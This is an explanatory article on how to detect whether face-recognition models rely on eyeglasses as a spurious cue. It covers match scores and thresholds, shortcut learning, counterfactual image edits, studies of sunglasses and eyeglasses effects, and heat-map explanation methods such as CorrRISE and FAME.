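# Using explanation methods to detect that a face-recognition model relies on eyeglasses or another spurious cue

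## How a face-recognition model can come to rely on eyeglasses

Face-recognition software judges whether two images show the same person. Border gates use it to compare travellers with their passport photographs, and police forces use it to search collections of custody images. The software is a neural network, trained by adjusting millions of numerical weights on example photographs. No programmer specifies which parts of the picture should count, so the network can come to depend partly on something other than the face. Eyeglasses are an obvious candidate because they have strong edges, sit in the middle of the image and often appear on the same person from one photograph to the next. One way to check for this is to use an explanation method, a procedure for identifying which inputs, concepts or training examples a model's output depended on.

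### From two photographs to a decision

Deng, Guo and colleagues (2018), in *ArcFace*, set out a training method that researchers still use. Their software locates five points on the face, uses them to straighten and crop the picture to 112 × 112 pixels, and passes the crop through a network that returns 512 numbers. This list of numbers is the embedding, which biometrics engineers also call a template. To compare two images, the system takes their embeddings a and b and computes the cosine of the angle θ between them:

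match score = cos θ = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The score is 1 when the embeddings point in exactly the same direction and close to 0 when they have nothing in common.

The network learns to produce useful embeddings by sorting photographs of known people. One of the training sets in the ArcFace work held 5.8 million images of 85,000 people. Each person gets a reference direction, and training adjusts the weights so that every photograph lands near its own person's direction and far from everybody else's. For one photograph, the quantity that training tries to make small is

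L = −log( exp(s·cos(θ + m)) / [exp(s·cos(θ + m)) + Σⱼ exp(s·cos φⱼ)] )

where θ is now the angle to the right person's direction, the φⱼ are the angles to all the others, s is a fixed scale (64) and m is a margin (0.5 radians, or about 29 degrees). The margin makes each photograph look further from its own person than it really is, which forces the network to pack one person's photographs more tightly together. After training, the engineers throw the reference directions away and keep the part that makes embeddings, which also works for people outside the training set.

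Any visible feature that brings a photograph closer to the right person and moves it away from the wrong ones makes L smaller, because this formula does not distinguish between eyes, noses and eyeglasses. If somebody wears the same heavy frames in most of their training photographs, using the frames to identify them will also make L smaller.

A face-recognition system declares that two images show the same person when their match score reaches a threshold. It can make two kinds of error. A false match is an impostor pair (images of two different people) that the system accepts, and a false non-match is a genuine pair (two images of one person) that it rejects. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases false non-matches, so one error rate means little without the other. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the best-known public tests, therefore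 fixes the false match rate and compares algorithms by their false non-match rates. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* sets each algorithm's threshold so that it accepts one impostor pair in 100,000. The default in NIST's main one-to-one test is stricter, at one in a million. At that setting, a mid-table entrant, Iris ID, rejected about 1.1% of genuine pairs in one category of border photographs, as the trade publication Biometric Update reported in March 2026.

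Outside the laboratory, the operator picks the threshold, and this choice can greatly affect the results. Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* cites police documents in which a higher threshold cut the share of searches with a potential match from 56% to 14%. Police chiefs reversed the change a month after ordering it because forces complained of fewer leads. The same effect of eyeglasses on the match score might therefore change many decisions at one threshold and hardly any at another.

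Verification, or one-to-one matching, compares one image with one claimed identity. Identification, or one-to-many matching, compares a "probe" image with a whole "gallery" of enrolled people. A developer can build identification from one-to-one comparisons by scoring the probe against every gallery image and sorting the results. For aircraft boarding, where NIST expects little human intervention, the system then applies a threshold. A police investigator may instead review the top-ranked candidates.

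When a model identifies a face by ranking gallery images, a stranger in similar glasses can cause an error just by scoring higher than the right person. *Impact of Sunglasses on One-to-Many Facial Identification Accuracy* (Tian, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compares the probe's best score against the same person's gallery images with its best score against anyone else's, and counts an error whenever the stranger's score is higher, without applying a threshold. A bigger gallery contains more strangers who could cause such an error.

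An attribute classifier takes one face and returns a label such as "male" or "smiling", without trying to identify the person. *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?* (2021) used a Microsoft tool to label gender and ArcFace embeddings to match faces. Impostor pairs, which show two different people, had higher match scores when both faces received the same gender label than when the labels differed. Two strangers can evidently score as more alike because they share a visible trait, which raises the question of whether glasses are such a trait.

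### Spurious cues and shortcuts

A spurious cue is a feature that correlates with the right answer in the training data but is not part of the task itself. A shortcut is a decision rule based on such a cue. It works on the usual test data but fails when the cue no longer correlates with the answer. The term comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which used it to group failures that different research communities had described under different names.

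In one toy example, a small network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network does very well on new pictures with the same layout, but drops to random guessing when the experimenters move the shapes around, because it had learned to classify them by location. At least three rules fit the original pictures equally well. The network could use shape, location, or the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. Nothing in the training data favored shape, the rule that people had in mind.

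A much older case is Clever Hans, a horse that the German mathematics teacher Wilhelm von Osten exhibited in the early 1900s. Hans answered arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof. A commission of 13 people investigated in 1904 and found no trickery. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied whether Hans could see the questioner and whether the questioner knew the answer. Hans got 50 of 56 answers right when he could see the questioner, but only 2 of 35 when he could not. He also failed when the questioner did not know the answer. Hans had been reading small, involuntary changes in the questioner's posture as the taps approached the right number. "Clever Hans" has since become a common name in machine learning for a model that gets correct answers by relying on a spurious cue.

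Critics of Pfungst pointed out that he had shown Clever Hans's performance collapsed without the cue, but had never produced a wrong answer by deliberately giving the cue at the wrong moment. With photographs, an investigator can attempt both tests by removing glasses from one face and adding them to another.

Ordinary testing misses shortcuts because developers usually split one collection of data at random into a training set and a test set, so any cue that correlates with the right answer in one also does in the other. A rule based on the cue then scores the same as a rule based on the real task. Only data in which the cue no longer predicts the right answer can distinguish the two rules, and Geirhos and colleagues point out that collecting more data of the same kind does not usually help.

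In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) trained a classifier to recognise smiles in photographs that all carried a watermark, usually bolder on the smiling faces. The classifier learned to use the watermark, sometimes without using the shape of the mouth at all. This would have improved its score on a test set with the same watermarks.

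Face-recognition benchmarks try to prevent networks from benefiting from memorising particular people by keeping test subjects out of the training data. Deng and colleagues, for instance, removed anyone who also appeared in a test. But if test subjects, like training subjects, tend to keep their glasses on from photograph to photograph, a rule that treats matching glasses as evidence that two photographs show the same person will still improve the score. Standard scores can also hide large differences in how models cope with eyewear. Tian and colleagues trained models on data with different shares of sunglasses images, from none to 23%. Average accuracy on five standard test sets stayed between 95.0% and 95.4%, while the error rate in searches for white women wearing sunglasses fell by 43% across that range.

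### Three meanings of "relies on glasses"

People use the phrase for at least three different situations, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

A recognition model may falsely match two strangers because both wear glasses. The glasses push both embeddings in a common direction, which shrinks the angle between them. A pair whose similarity would have been just below the match threshold then rises above it. This is a shortcut because the model has treated similar eyewear as evidence that the faces match.

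The model may also fail to match two photos of the same person because glasses hide the eyes. This error is a false non-match, and it need not involve a shortcut. A model that used only the face would also do worse with part of the face covered, as a human observer would.

In practice, this second situation is hard to isolate. Tian and colleagues distinguish the loss of the features that sunglasses cover from the mismatch that arises when only one image has sunglasses. When they added synthetic sunglasses to the gallery photographs as well, they recovered up to 38% of the lost accuracy, even though this covered more of the face. If hidden eyes explained all of the loss, the change should have recovered none of it. A low score for a genuine pair may therefore reflect both missing information, which is not a fault in the model, and a response to the glasses themselves, which might be.

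The remaining case concerns attribute classifiers. If glasses are more common among the older people in the training photographs, a model that estimates age can use them as a shortcut in place of wrinkles and grey hair, and will then tend to overestimate the age of young people who wear them. Such correlations are common in data sets. *Beyond Identity* (Terhörst, Fährmann and colleagues, 2020) found that the large majority of men in CelebA, a collection of more than 200,000 celebrity photographs, wear no lipstick, earrings or make-up, so a gender classifier could be fairly accurate using these cues alone. But finding that a gender classifier relies on glasses isn't direct evidence about a recognition model, which has a different output and usually different training.

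To tell these situations apart, an investigator has to examine impostor pairs for the matched strangers, genuine pairs for the hidden eyes, and single labelled faces for the classifier. Knowing only that the output changes when the glasses are removed is not enough to identify which situation applies.

### Why glasses are a hard case

Glasses carry some information about identity because many people wear them every day. Suppose, for illustration, that 30% of people wear glasses in every photograph and the rest never do. Two photographs of the same person will both show glasses 30% of the time, while photographs of two strangers will both show them 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3). Seeing glasses in both pictures therefore multiplies the odds that they show the same person by about 3.3. This is weak evidence for a system that may accept only one impostor pair in a million, but it is still useful,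 so training of the kind described above is likely to teach the model to use it.

Eyeglasses are a spurious cue because the system is meant to identify people, and a person remains the same person after taking their glasses off, while someone else can buy the same frames. Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder", though few people would disagree about it here. It is harder to decide how much dependence is too much. Any model trained on everyday photographs will probably give glasses some small weight, so it is more useful to estimate how far glasses move the score, and how many decisions change as a result, than to give a yes-or-no verdict.

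There is good evidence that face embeddings retain information about eyeglasses. Terhörst and colleagues trained a separate classifier to predict attributes from embeddings. On CelebA, it detected eyeglasses with 90.6% accuracy from ArcFace embeddings and 97.3% from those of FaceNet, another recognition model (both figures weight wearers and non-wearers equally). Developers want recognition to be robust to changeable attributes like eyewear, yet the classifier predicted these more accurately than the shape of the nose or mouth. Glasses may still make little difference to a match score, because a separate classifier can detect a signal too faint to affect the angle between two embeddings.

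Glasses sit around the eyes, a region that *Does Melania Trump have a body double* (2021) describes as very discriminative. A model that attends to this region may be responding to the frames, the eyes behind them, or both. Removing the glasses also changes the visible face, even if the lenses are clear, because strong lenses for short sight make the eyes look smaller. However, Spetlik, Futschik and colleagues (2026), who built software to remove glasses from video, found in *Unwarping the Lens* that replacing only the frames lowers the match score even when the eye area is untouched, which suggests that the frames themselves affect recognition.

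### The families of explanation method

Delzer and Bender separate local methods, which account for a single output, from global ones, which describe how a model behaves in general. The approaches that matter for eyeglasses are these:

- Counterfactual edits produce a changed copy of an image that differs in one attribute only, such as the glasses, and show whether the output changes with it.
- Heat maps, also known as saliency or attribution maps, mark how much each region of an image contributed to an output.
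- Internal methods look inside the model, either for a concept direction (a direction in its internal space that corresponds to a human-readable attribute such as wearing glasses) or with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites an embedding as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary.
- Written explanations come from vision-language models, which take in images and text and can answer in words when a user asks why two faces match.
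- Discovery methods group large numbers of heat maps by similarity, so that a person can look through the groups for a cue that nobody had thought to test.

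## Changing only the glasses and measuring the match score

The most direct way to test whether a recognition model responds to glasses is to change only the glasses in a photograph and measure how much the match score changes. A match score comes from two images, so the test compares three conditions: glasses in neither image, in one, or in both.

Results for genuine and impostor pairs should be reported separately, because a model's response to glasses can lower the scores of genuine pairs and raise those of impostor pairs. The average over all pairs could then barely change even though the system makes more false non-matches and more false matches.

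Averages can also mislead within each group, since only the highest impostor scores lead to false matches and only the lowest genuine scores lead to false non-matches. Therezien, Clémençon and colleagues (2026), in *On Pairwise Quantile Regression*, describe a way to estimate these extremes from the attributes of both images. They fit a function q(z, z′), where z and z′ describe the two images, by minimising the "pinball loss" over all pairs:

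ρ(u) = τ·u if u ≥ 0, and (1 − τ)·|u| if u < 0

Here u is the actual score minus the estimate. With τ = 0.999, the loss penalizes an estimate that is too low 999 times as heavily as one that is too high by the same amount, so the best fit is the score that 99.9% of such pairs fall below. To apply this to glasses, an investigator could set z to 1 for an image with glasses and 0 for one without, fit q to impostor pairs, and compare q(0, 0), q(0, 1) and q(1, 1).

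The photographs can be real or edited. *Face Synthesis for Eyeglass-Robust Face Recognition* (2018) introduced MeGlass, a collection of real photographs of 1,710 people with and without glasses. Its test set has two photographs with glasses and two without for each person, enough to fill all three conditions for both genuine and impostor pairs. But two real photographs of a person also differ in pose, lighting and perhaps age. Editing a single photograph holds these constant, if the edit changes only the glasses.

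### An invented example

Suppose that each embedding consists of an identity vector of length 1, which differs from person to person, plus a glasses vector if the person wears glasses. The glasses vector has length 0.6, is the same for everyone, and is perpendicular to every identity vector. The system declares a match when the score is 0.30 or higher.

If c is the cosine between the two identity vectors and w is the length of the glasses component, the match score is:

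- c when neither person wears glasses
- c / √(1 + w²) when one does
- (c + w²) / (1 + w²) when both do

Adding glasses to one image makes its embedding longer without bringing it closer to the other, so the cosine falls. Adding them to both images gives the two embeddings a shared component, which adds w² (here 0.36) to the cosine's numerator.

| Pair | Neither wears glasses | One does | Both do |
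|---|---|---|---|
| Two strangers (c = 0.10) | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.34 |
| The same person (c = 0.33) | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.51 |

The strangers become a false match when both wear glasses, and the genuine pair becomes a false non-match when only one image shows glasses. The strangers' score barely changes when only one of them wears glasses, so an investigator who tested impostor pairs only in that condition would wrongly conclude that glasses don't affect impostor scores.

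The formulas also show that when both images have glasses, the system accepts any two strangers who would have scored about 0.05 or more without them. When only one image has glasses, the system newly rejects only those genuine pairs that would otherwise have scored between 0.30 and 0.35.

Real frames vary, so assuming that glasses add the same component for everybody gives the largest possible estimate of the effect. If two different frames added components with a cosine of 0.5 between them, the strangers would score 0.21 when both wore glasses, well short of a match. A thorough test therefore includes strangers in identical frames and strangers in different frames.

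A component of 0.6 is plausible. Spetlik and colleagues collected 72 pairs of photographs, each showing one person before and after taking off eyeglasses, and the pairs' ArcFace scores averaged 0.87. The invented model gives 1/√1.36, or 0.86, for two photographs that differ only in the glasses. Some of the real drop probably came from small changes between the two shots and from the parts of the face that the glasses had covered. The measurement also doesn't show whether different people's glasses move their embeddings in the same direction, which is what matters for false matches.

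### Adding sunglasses to 15,088 photographs

Tian and colleagues ran a large test of this kind in December 2024, using sunglasses. They started with 15,088 frontal photographs of 1,262 white men and women, taken in a controlled setting over several sessions. They then used FaceLab, a commercial app, to make a copy of each photograph with sunglasses added. They chose FaceLab because the generative models of the time could not add sunglasses reliably.

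Each person's most recent photograph served as the probe and their older ones went into the gallery. For every probe, the researchers recorded the best genuine score and the best impostor score. They then added sunglasses to the probes only, and measured how far each set of scores had moved. Their measure, d-prime, is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores:

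d′ = |μ₁ − μ₂| / √((σ₁² + σ₂²) / 2)

For AdaFace, a recognition model that adapts its training margin to the quality of each image, the shift in genuine scores was large, with a d′ of 2.67 for women and 2.83 for men. The impostor scores shifted much less, by 0.30 and 0.44. The results for ArcFace were similar. Shrinking the probe to 37 × 37 pixels shifted the genuine scores about as much as sunglasses did, although the photograph with sunglasses still looks sharp to a person.

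Few decisions changed, however. With AdaFace, 3 of the 575 women's probes scored higher against a stranger than against the right person, and none of the men's did. ArcFace made no such errors. The photographs were good and the gallery was small, so most genuine scores could fall a long way and still exceed every stranger's. When the probes were also blurred, AdaFace misidentified 26 of the 575 women. A score shift that looks harmless on studio photographs can therefore matter a good deal on security-camera frames.

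These results alone do not show that the models use sunglasses as a cue. In the invented example, glasses on one side cut every score by about 14%, which in absolute terms is a large drop for a genuine pair with a high score and a tiny one for two strangers. But if the glasses only removed information about the eyes, genuine scores would also fall and impostor scores would also stay nearly unchanged.

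### Hidden eyes or a shared cue?

Putting sunglasses on the faces in both images of a pair helps to separate these explanations. If the model responds to the sunglasses themselves, match scores for two images of the same person should partly recover, and scores for images of different people should rise as well.

When Tian and colleagues added sunglasses to every gallery image, they recovered 28% to 38% of the lost accuracy, depending on the model and on whether the searches were for women or men. Adding sunglasses to only one of each person's roughly 11 images recovered 10% to 16%. Hidden eyes alone cannot explain this recovery.

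With sunglasses on every gallery image, AdaFace's impostor scores shifted more than its genuine scores. The impostor scores shifted by a d′ of 1.66 for women and 1.84 for men, compared with 1.32 and 1.62 for the genuine scores. The paper does not state the baseline for these figures, but they grow as more gallery images get sunglasses, which suggests a comparison with searches in which only the probe had them. The d′ values also don't show the direction of a shift. Both sets of scores most likely rose, because if the impostor scores had fallen while the genuine scores rose, the searches should have recovered much more of their accuracy.

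On that reading, the strangers behave like those in the invented example, whose score hardly changes when one of them wears glasses and jumps when both do. This is good evidence for a shared cue, but the jump has other possible causes. Eyes help to tell strangers apart, so covering them may make two faces look more alike. The same app also drew the sunglasses in both images, and the model may have picked up on something in its drawing style. Using clear lenses would largely remove the first problem, and using photographs of people wearing real glasses would largely remove the second.

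The researchers compared the app's sunglasses with real ones using the AR face database, in which people posed both with and without sunglasses. A photograph of someone smiling matched a photograph of them in real sunglasses less well than it matched a neutral photograph of them with sunglasses drawn on. In a smaller check, an original photograph scored 0.773 against one with real sunglasses and 0.819 against its own edited copy, though the edited copy had the advantage of being the same photograph underneath. Tian and colleagues took these results as confirmation that the app preserves identity, and suggested that bright reflections on real lenses might explain the difference. The lower scores for real sunglasses also mean that drawn ones probably understate their effect.

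As the previous section described, adding more sunglasses images to the training data reduced errors, and generated images worked better than real ones. For women in sunglasses, the error rate fell by 57% with images from Vec2Face, a face generator, and by 43% with real photographs. Training cannot recover eyes that the lenses hide, so the original models must have been making poor use of what was visible. They might have improved either by learning to ignore sunglasses or by learning to use more information from the mouth and jaw, but the error rate alone is not enough to tell which.

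### Comparing wearers with non-wearers

Researchers can also compare unedited photographs of people who wear glasses with those of people who do not. In *A Comprehensive Study on Face Recognition Biases Beyond Demographics*, Terhörst, Kolf and colleagues (2021) did this for 47 attributes, using 3.3 million photographs of about 9,000 people. They measured error rates separately for images with and without each attribute.

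At a false match rate of one in 1,000, ArcFace rejected 9.1% of genuine pairs with glasses and 6.5% of those without. FaceNet rejected 43.2% with glasses and 29.2% without. The rejection rate was about 40% higher with glasses for ArcFace and 48% higher for FaceNet.

Groups of different sizes can have different error rates by chance. To check for this, the researchers drew random control groups without regard to glasses, six the size of the group with glasses and six the size of the group without. They treated a result as valid if the error rates of the two sets of control groups differed by less than 10%. For eyeglasses, the difference was about 5% with ArcFace and 3% with FaceNet, in the opposite direction from the gap between the groups with and without glasses, so group size does not explain that gap.

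The gap depends on which label is used, though. The same database has a separate label for "no eyewear", and with that label ArcFace rejected 6.4% of genuine pairs without eyewear and 6.6% of the rest. The control groups for this label differed by 14%, so the comparison is not valid by the researchers' own rule, but it is still a reason not to rely too heavily on a single figure.

A bigger problem, which control groups cannot fix, is that people who wear glasses differ from other people in other ways. Beards are an example. ArcFace rejected 8.1% of genuine pairs without beards and 5.6% of those with beards. Terhörst and colleagues suggest that men keep their beards for years, so the networks learn to use them for recognition. That may be right, and the same could apply to people who never change their frames. But the group without beards presumably includes nearly all the women, and ArcFace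 also had a higher error rate for women than for men.

The study has no mixed pairs either, because it compares images with glasses only to other images with glasses. It also fixes the false match rate within each group, which implies a separate threshold for each. In the invented example, the gap between the genuine pair and the strangers shrinks from 0.23 to 0.17 when everybody wears glasses. A threshold high enough to reject the strangers would then reject more genuine pairs. So extra false non-matches in these figures could come from a cue that makes strangers look alike or from glasses hiding the eyes.

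Leroy, Mastropietro and colleagues (2025), in *Attributes Shape the Embedding Space of Face Recognition Models*, tested 40 attributes in five models. They used one photograph per person from a cleaned-up part of CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, so every comparison was between two different people. For each attribute, they compared the distances between people who share it with the distances between people who do not. They summarised the difference with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, which is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap.

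For a large majority of the attributes, the two sets of distances differed by more than chance would explain. All the statistics were well below 1, so no attribute split the embeddings into separate clusters. Attributes that rarely change between photographs of a person, such as baldness, tended to have larger effects than changeable ones such as smiling. Eyeglasses were among the 40 attributes, but the paper shows their result only in graphs, without numbers. If glasses follow this pattern, they should matter more in a collection where people keep them on than in one where people often take them off.

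The same paper introduces invariance energy, a measure based on the direction in which an embedding moves when one attribute of a face changes slightly. The researchers compare this direction with the directions for similar embeddings of the same person, then average 1 minus the cosine between them. A value of 0 means that the attribute always moves the embedding in the same direction, which is a sign that the model is sensitive to it. A value of 1 means that the directions are, on average, unrelated.

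They calculated this energy for pose, age, hair colour, illumination, expression, brightness, hue and image quality, but not for eyeglasses. Glasses would not fit the method easily because it relies on small, continuous changes, and a person either wears glasses or does not. An investigator with photographs of many people with and without glasses can still use the idea by checking whether the glasses move all the embeddings in a similar direction. If they do, the embeddings of strangers in glasses will move closer together, as in the invented example.

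### How people do on the same test

Glasses also affect how people match faces. Kramer and Ritchie (2016), in *Disguising Superman*, showed students pairs of photographs of unfamiliar faces and asked whether each pair showed the same person. A third of the pairs had no glasses, a third had glasses in both photographs and a third had them in only one. The photographs came from the internet and showed each person on different occasions, so that students could not rely on matching clothes or backgrounds.

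The 52 students whose results counted were right 80.9% of the time when neither face had glasses, and did about equally well when both did. They did worse when only one face had glasses. FOX 26 Houston's *Wearing glasses could be the ultimate disguise* reported a 6% drop, which takes accuracy to about 75%. The students were also more likely to answer "different" on those pairs.

The students also seem to have used matching glasses as evidence. When two photographs showed the same person in identical glasses, they got 90.2% right, compared with 79.2% when that person wore different glasses. They also leaned slightly towards answering "same" when both photographs showed glasses, but this tendency was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

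A drop in a model's genuine scores on mixed pairs is therefore not unique to machines. The human figures can't be used to set an acceptable level of error for a border gate, because the participants were untrained students judging difficult photographs. But the experiment shows that the paired design can detect reliance on glasses in people, where nobody can inspect an embedding, and that it is worth recording whether the frames are the same.

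### Generating the edits automatically

Drawing glasses onto photographs tests only a cue that somebody already suspects. With a face generator, researchers can make many kinds of change and find the ones that affect a model's output. *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (Chen, Weissl and Stocco, 2026) describes Detect, a tool that does this with StyleGAN, a network that produces realistic pictures from random numbers. StyleGAN has 9,088 adjustable internal numbers, called style channels, many of which control one visible property, such as eyebrow shape.

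The tested models are attribute classifiers that detect whether a face is wearing glasses. Glasses are therefore the correct cue for this task, and eyebrows, skin colour and lighting are spurious ones. In face recognition, glasses are the spurious cue, while eyebrows are a valid cue because they are part of the face.

Detect works in four steps:

1. StyleGAN generates a face, and the classifier gives it a logit. This is the raw number behind its answer, positive for "glasses" and negative for "no glasses".
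2. The tool estimates how sensitive the logit is to each style channel. It does this by calculating gradients (the rate at which the logit changes as the channel changes) and averaging them over ten slightly perturbed copies. It keeps the 15 most sensitive channels in each of StyleGAN's coarse and middle layers and the top five in each fine layer.
3. It changes one of these channels at a time, in the direction that should weaken the classifier's answer, and generates the face again. If the logit shifts by more than 40% of its original value, the channel counts as influential.
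4. A vision-language model sees the original face, the changed face and a mask of the differences, and judges whether the glasses have changed. After a majority vote over several faces, the tool labels the channel as relevant to the task or spurious.

The 40% rule in the third step can flag changes that leave the classifier's answer the same. If a logit falls from 5 to 2.9, the channel counts as influential, but the implied probability of glasses only falls from 99.3% to 94.8%. Detect therefore identifies what a classifier is sensitive to, and many of the changes it flags would not cause an error.

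Chen and colleagues used it to compare two classifiers that look equally good on ordinary tests. They trained the first, a standard image network called ResNet50, in full on CelebA, and it detected glasses with 99.7% accuracy. The second, SWAG, combined a large pretrained network, whose weights they left fixed, with a small trained part at the end, and it scored 99.2%. Of the influential channels, 65% were relevant to glasses in the ResNet50 and only 41% in SWAG.

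The spurious channels also differed in kind, even though the two models had nearly the same accuracy. The ResNet50 responded to details such as eyebrow height, clothing and frame style, while SWAG responded more to face width and lighting. The exact percentages depend on the 40% cut-off and on the vision-language model's labels, which mostly matched those of human annotators, but less closely on this task than on identifying whether a face had glasses.

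To use the same procedure on a recognition model, an investigator would have to replace the logit with a match score against a fixed second photograph, and treat glasses as irrelevant to the task. Calculating gradients requires access to the model's weights, which the buyer of a commercial system rarely has. Detect can instead change each channel slightly and observe the output, but this took about 140 seconds per face rather than 6, and the channels it found had a much weaker effect.

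### When an edit changes more than the glasses

All these tests depend on the edit changing only its intended target. *Unsupervised Eyeglasses Removal in the Wild* (Hu, Zheng and colleagues, 2019) points out that conventional generators often disturb other parts of the face when they remove glasses. The paper's system encodes the eye area separately from the rest of the face and swaps only the eye-area code between a face with glasses and one without. This keeps the changes local, but it also replaces the person's eyes with invented ones.

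StyleGAN's channels are not perfectly separate. Chen and colleagues cite a score of 0.75 for how well the channels isolate single properties, which is better than the 0.54 for another way of controlling the same generator but still well short of 1. They acknowledge that changing the glasses may slightly alter the nearby shading or the shape of the eyebrows. They ignore such side effects and count the channel as relevant. This does little harm when the task is to detect glasses, but it could give the wrong answer in a test of face recognition, because eyebrows help to identify people.

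Suppose that a recognition model ignores glasses and that a genuine pair scores 0.33. An editor adds glasses to one photograph and accidentally thickens the eyebrows, which lowers the score to 0.28, the same result as in the invented example, where the glasses caused the drop. If the editor also tends to give everybody similar eyebrows, adding glasses to photographs of two strangers will raise their score, which will look like the effect of a shared cue.

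Edits can also change too little. Spetlik and colleagues compared several programs for removing glasses by measuring the ArcFace score between each original image and its edited version. Their own program averaged 0.89, close to the 0.87 they had measured when people physically took their glasses off. One program averaged 0.95, but only because it left the eye area mostly unchanged, so using it would make a recognition model look less sensitive to glasses than it is. Two programs based on diffusion models, another type of image generator, scored below 0.32. They had in effect produced a different person, so a test using them would wrongly attribute nearly all of the lost similarity to the glasses.

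Fully generated faces cause a separate problem because impostor pairs can be too alike. *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison* (2026) reports that each synthetic person in its test set had a similarity of 0.85 to 0.93 to the nearest other synthetic person, compared with 0.25 to 0.37 for real people. Many such pairs would count as matches even without glasses. Their scores also have less room to rise. In the invented example, adding glasses to both faces raises the score of two strangers by 0.24 if they start at 0.10, but by only 0.03 if they start at 0.90.

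An investigator can check an edit in three simple ways. One is to pass a photograph through the generator without asking for any change and measure how far the match score falls, since that drop has nothing to do with glasses. Another is to make only the suspected side effect, such as a change to the eyebrows. A third is to repeat the test on a smaller set of real photographs, such as MeGlass, and see whether the scores move in the same direction and by a similar amount. An investigator with access to the embeddings can avoid image editing by removing the glasses component from the embedding itself, if there is a reliable way to find it.

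## Heat maps that show which parts of a face raise the match score

A heat map rates every pixel of a face at once, so it can reveal a cue that nobody thought to test by editing the image. If it highlights the frames, the investigator can then edit the image to check whether the model relies on them. But the eyes lie right behind the glasses, and nearly every face-recognition model uses the eyes, so a highlight there may not come from the glasses.

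### From one image to two

Most heat-map methods were designed for classifiers, which take one image and give it a score for each class in a fixed list. A map for "cat" marks the pixels that raise the cat score. A face-recognition model produces a match score for two images instead of class scores.

The map therefore depends on both images being compared. If a man wears glasses in one photograph, the frames might be hot on its map when the other photograph shows him in the same glasses, and cold when it shows him without any. Each pair needs two maps, one for each image.

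In *Towards Visual Saliency Explanations of Face Verification*, Lu, Xu and Ebrahimi add that an explanation should mark similar regions when the system accepts a pair of photographs and dissimilar regions when it rejects one. If the system matches two strangers because of their glasses, the similarity map should highlight the frames. If it rejects two photographs of the same person because only one shows glasses, the dissimilarity map should highlight the frames.

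Zhang and Günther (2026) point out in *FAME* that dissimilarity maps are hard to check, because people can hardly tell which regions of two different faces should be the most dissimilar. Zhang and Günther produce these maps but base their analysis on the similarity maps.

### CorrRISE: darkening parts of the face at random

Lu and colleagues propose a method called CorrRISE, which needs nothing from the model except match scores. For images A and B, it works like this:

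1. Generate 500 masks. Each mask darkens 10 square patches, 30 pixels wide, at random positions and by random amounts.
2. Apply each mask to image A, and compute the match score between the masked A and the untouched B.
3. For each pixel, calculate the Pearson correlation between the mask's value at that pixel and the match score, across all 500 masks.
4. Put the positive correlations in the similarity map and the negative ones in the dissimilarity map. Then do the same for image B.

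As a formula, the heat at pixel (i, j) is

H(i, j) = corr( Mₖ(i, j), sₖ ), k = 1, …, 500

where Mₖ is the k-th mask (1 leaves a pixel alone and 0 turns it black) and sₖ is the resulting score. If the score tends to fall whenever a pixel goes dark, the correlation is positive, and the pixel was helping the match.

CorrRISE masks only one image at a time, because a recognition model will accept two unrelated faces as a match if they carry the same mask. The mask's dark squares become a shared cue, like the glasses in the previous section.

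Lu and colleagues also checked whether the maps depend on the model, since a method could produce convincing maps just by highlighting the middle of every face. When they replaced the model's weights with random numbers, the maps turned into nonsense, as they should.

For glasses, the main weakness of these heat maps is their low resolution. A 30-pixel patch covers more than a quarter of the width of a standard 112-pixel crop, so a patch that hides part of the frame usually also hides some of the eye or eyebrow. Smaller patches would better separate the frame from these features, but each would change the score less, so the method would need more masks to find the effect.

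### Feature-guided gradient backpropagation

An investigator with access to the model's weights can instead calculate gradients with respect to the pixels. The gradient of the match score can fluctuate sharply between almost identical images, which makes the maps speckled. Lu, Xu and Ebrahimi (2024), in *Explainable Face Verification via Feature-Guided Gradient Backpropagation*, deal with this by calculating a separate gradient map for each number in the embedding and then combining the maps.

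Call the two embeddings a and b, and the threshold t. For the k-th number in the embedding of image A:

Gₖ = ∂aₖ / ∂(image A)

wₖ = aₖbₖ / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

H = Σₖ ( |Gₖ| / ‖Gₖ‖ ) · ( wₖ − t/N )

Dividing by ‖Gₖ‖ puts all the gradient maps on the same scale, so a gradient that is tiny for this image still counts. The weight wₖ is the k-th number's contribution to the match score. Pixels where H is positive go into the similarity map and the rest into the dissimilarity map.

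The wₖ add up to the match score, so the weights in the last bracket add up to the match score minus the threshold. An embedding number adds heat if its wₖ is more than an equal share of the threshold, and otherwise takes heat away. The map therefore depends on the threshold the operator sets as well as on the model. If a police force raises its threshold, the eyeglass frames can move from the similarity map to the dissimilarity map, even with the same photographs and model.

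### FAME: changing the image until the score moves

Zhang and Günther's method, whose full name is Feature Activation Map Explanation, avoids the threshold. It grew out of an adversarial attack, a technique for making small changes to an image that cause a network to give a different answer. To find the regions that support a match, FAME lowers the score and records which pixels it had to change:

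1. Start with x̄, a copy of the original image x.
2. Calculate the gradient ∇s of the match score with respect to every pixel of x̄, while keeping the other image's embedding fixed.
3. Update the copy: x̄ ← x̄ − η · ∇s / max|∇s|, with η = 1/255. The most sensitive pixel changes by one brightness level, and the others change by less.
4. Repeat the second and third steps 500 times.
5. Take the total change |x̄ − x|, convert it to grey, blur it and scale it so that the hottest point is 1.

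For a dissimilarity map, the same procedure raises the score instead. The goal is a small change that moves the score, but the procedure does not guarantee the smallest one.

FAME's heat map marks the places where a change would lower the match score, which are not necessarily the places that produced it. Suppose bare skin around the eyes has no effect on a model's score but eyeglass frames have a large one. FAME could lower the score by drawing faint frame-like edges on that skin, and the map would then highlight the skin in a photograph without glasses.

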